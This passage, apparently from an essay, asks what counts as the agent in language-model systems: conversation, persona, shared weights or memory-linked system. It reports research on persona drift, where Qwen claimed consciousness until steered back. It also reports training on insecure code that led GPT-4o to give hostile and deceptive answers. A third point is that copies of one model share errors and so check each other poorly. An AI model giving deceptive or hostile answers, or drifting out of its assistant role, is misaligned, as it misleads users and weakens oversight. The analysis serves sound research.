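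| Character | The same as the conversation | None of its own | Possibly (Beckmann and Butlin) |
| Model with tools and memory | Yes, if results change its stored notes and the notes change what it does | Yes, a wider one | If the tools contribute to many kinds of task |
| Training process | Yes (Kenton and colleagues) | Unclear | Unclear |

Memory matters most in the column on adaptation. An assistant that learns in one conversation that its holiday advice went badly will give the next user the same advice unless something stores the lesson. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) asks which process bears the consequences that people attribute to a character, and argues that a persona may last only because the surrounding infrastructure stores a record of it. This is a good objection to crediting the character alone, but a weaker one to crediting the larger system, since someone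 who includes the memory store in the agent can reply that people also rely on their memories to stay the same.

The case for the conversation's internal organisation rests on how a language model works. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token it stores intermediate results that it uses to generate later ones. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, generating the token after the first 100 draws on 64,000 links to these stored results. They argue that the links carry something like beliefs and intentions, which Birch's picture of a bare transcript leaves out. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one about grabbing a carrot. A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

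A different model that took over in the middle of the line could not use those stored results. It would have to reread the text and might aim for "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model means a different mind, whereas Chalmers's thread continues through the switch. Neither side proposes it, but the predictive criterion suggests deciding particular cases by checking whether knowing about the switch improves forecasts of the replies. If the two models behave almost alike, describing them as a single thread is simpler and loses little predictive accuracy.

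### Whether the character holds when the context changes

A character is useful for prediction only if it stays the same or changes predictably when the prompt changes. Beckmann and Butlin review several recent experiments on this.

The most systematic study is by Lu and colleagues (2026), who asked three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. The recordings have thousands of dimensions, but most of the differences between roles lie along a few of them. Four dimensions account for 70 per cent of the variation in Google's Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the most important dimension, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, runs from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

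The researchers then held a conversation that gradually led Qwen to talk about its own experience. Qwen moved steadily away from the assistant's end of the axis and began to describe itself as conscious. When the researchers kept it from moving too far along the axis, it no longer described itself that way. So "it is a helpful assistant" predicted the early replies but not the later ones, and Qwen's position on the axis helped to determine which description predicted its replies.

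The coarse description here seems to capture real causes, which would make it preferable under Hoel's theory, but a description can account for variation without carrying causal information. Comparing the scales by Hoel's measure would require setting the model to many positions on these dimensions and recording where it moved next.

Beckmann and Butlin ran their own small experiment, again with Qwen. They took a conversation in which the model had drifted towards claiming consciousness. Without changing the text, they edited the results the model had stored while writing its earlier replies, moving them about 15 per cent towards the assistant's end. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. On 12 further questions, each answered ten times, the average score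 fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the other character).

The text was identical in both cases, so the transcript alone does not explain the replies. An observer would never notice this in normal use, because the same model recomputes almost exactly the same stored results whenever it processes the same text again. It took an intervention to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the stored results. This finding comes from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

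Training can also change the character far more broadly than the training material suggests. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code did not. Later experiments produced similar shifts without further training, by filling a conversation with risky financial advice or facts about Hitler. An observer who had tested only the original assistant on ordinary questions would not have predicted these changes.

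A convincing performance is also weak evidence about which character is in control. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, may sound just like a model that has taken on the character more deeply. The difference shows when someone makes a harmful request, which only the assistant refuses.

Based on these findings, Beckmann and Butlin suggest two further candidates for the agent. One is the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active, so a large enough shift in persona replaces one mind with another. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, so the same assistant is present in every conversation where that persona is active. When personas change, treating either candidate as the agent gives better predictions than assuming a fixed "helpful assistant". The second also requires personas to be clearly distinct,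 with few states in between, and the evidence for that is still limited.

### Identical copies

Two copies of a language model that receive the same text and always choose the most probable next token will write the same reply, except for occasional differences caused by rounding. A search for clusters of related variables would group them together, as one such search did with identical solar panels. Giving new information to only one copy would separate them, because it would not affect the other.

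Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which weakens the correlation between copies' answers but does not remove it. Copies that answer the same questions are like the heaters in the neighbouring houses, which often matched because of the weather. An observer who knows which question the copies received learns nothing more about one copy's answer from the other's.

That holds only if the observer already knows how the model responds to each kind of question. If not, one copy's behavior is still evidence about the others, even when their inputs are different. Someone who finds that one copy misreads a certain type of chart should expect the others to misread it too. The shared weights are a common cause of the copies' behavior, and retraining the model would change every future copy.

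The number of agents therefore depends on the intervention. Changing one copy's input shows many agents, while changing the weights seems to show one. Counting copies separately works better for forecasting what a particular copy will say about a private conversation, but it can be badly misleading for judging whether copies can check one another's work. If a model misses one serious bug in ten and its mistakes are independent between copies, two copies will both miss only one in a hundred. If the mistakes come entirely from the weights, the second copy misses the same bugs as the first, and the rate stays at one in ten. The reviewers in the sepsis teams ran on the same model as the programmers, though Srinivasan and colleagues do not show that this is why review failed.

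Copies can also disagree. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who convince two copies, both portraying the same persona, of opposite claims about a recent event. If the persona is a single mind, it now believes both claims. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this mind would have branches, and that conflicting beliefs between branches are no stranger than a person's beliefs conflicting at different times. The comparison is imperfect because a person's later self usually remembers the earlier one, while the branches have no access to each other. A shared memory store would make a single mind much more plausible, and one could test for it by telling one branch a fact and questioning the other.

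### A procedure for unclear cases

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer complaints. The model handles thousands of conversations, reads and writes a shared file of notes, and follows instructions that the staff sometimes revise. To find out where the agent begins and ends, an investigator could start by listing several possible boundaries: a single conversation, all the conversations plus the shared notes, or the conversations, notes and staff together. For each boundary, the investigator needs a description of the system in terms of goals and a rival one that treats it as a device, such as "it applies the refund policy line by line". The investigator should also compare both descriptions with blind guessing.

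Next, the investigator changes an input in one place and sees where the effects appear. For example, they could tell the model in one conversation that a depot has flooded. If the model then warns customers in other conversations about delays, but only when the shared notes are switched on, the notes connect the conversations.

Testing how a system responds to changed consequences takes longer, because a single conversation may end before anything can adapt. For a trial period, the shop could arrange that giving a customer a voucher no longer settles a complaint. If the model records that vouchers have stopped working and offers fewer of them the following week, the system consisting of the model and its notes has adapted. If nothing changes until the staff rewrite the instructions, it is the larger system, including the staff, that has adapted. The investigator should decide beforehand how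 long to wait, because almost any system that includes the people who maintain it will change eventually.

Finally, the investigator compares the descriptions on situations not used to form them. Suppose that over 100 new complaints, the best description of a single conversation gives the replies actually made a geometric average probability of 50 per cent. Including the notes raises this to 70 per cent, and including the staff as well raises it to 71. If the descriptions with and without the notes were equally probable beforehand, the odds in favour of including the notes are now about 400 trillion to one. Adding the staff improves the odds by a factor of only about four, which hardly justifies the more complicated description. Over a year in which the instructions changed every month, including the staff might make a large difference.

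The new complaints should differ from the old ones in the ways that matter for the intended use. If the shop plans to let the model issue refunds without approval, the test needs to include customers who lie, notes that contain mistakes, and several copies of the model working at once. A description that accurately predicts the model's behaviour with honest customers may fail to predict its behaviour with dishonest ones.
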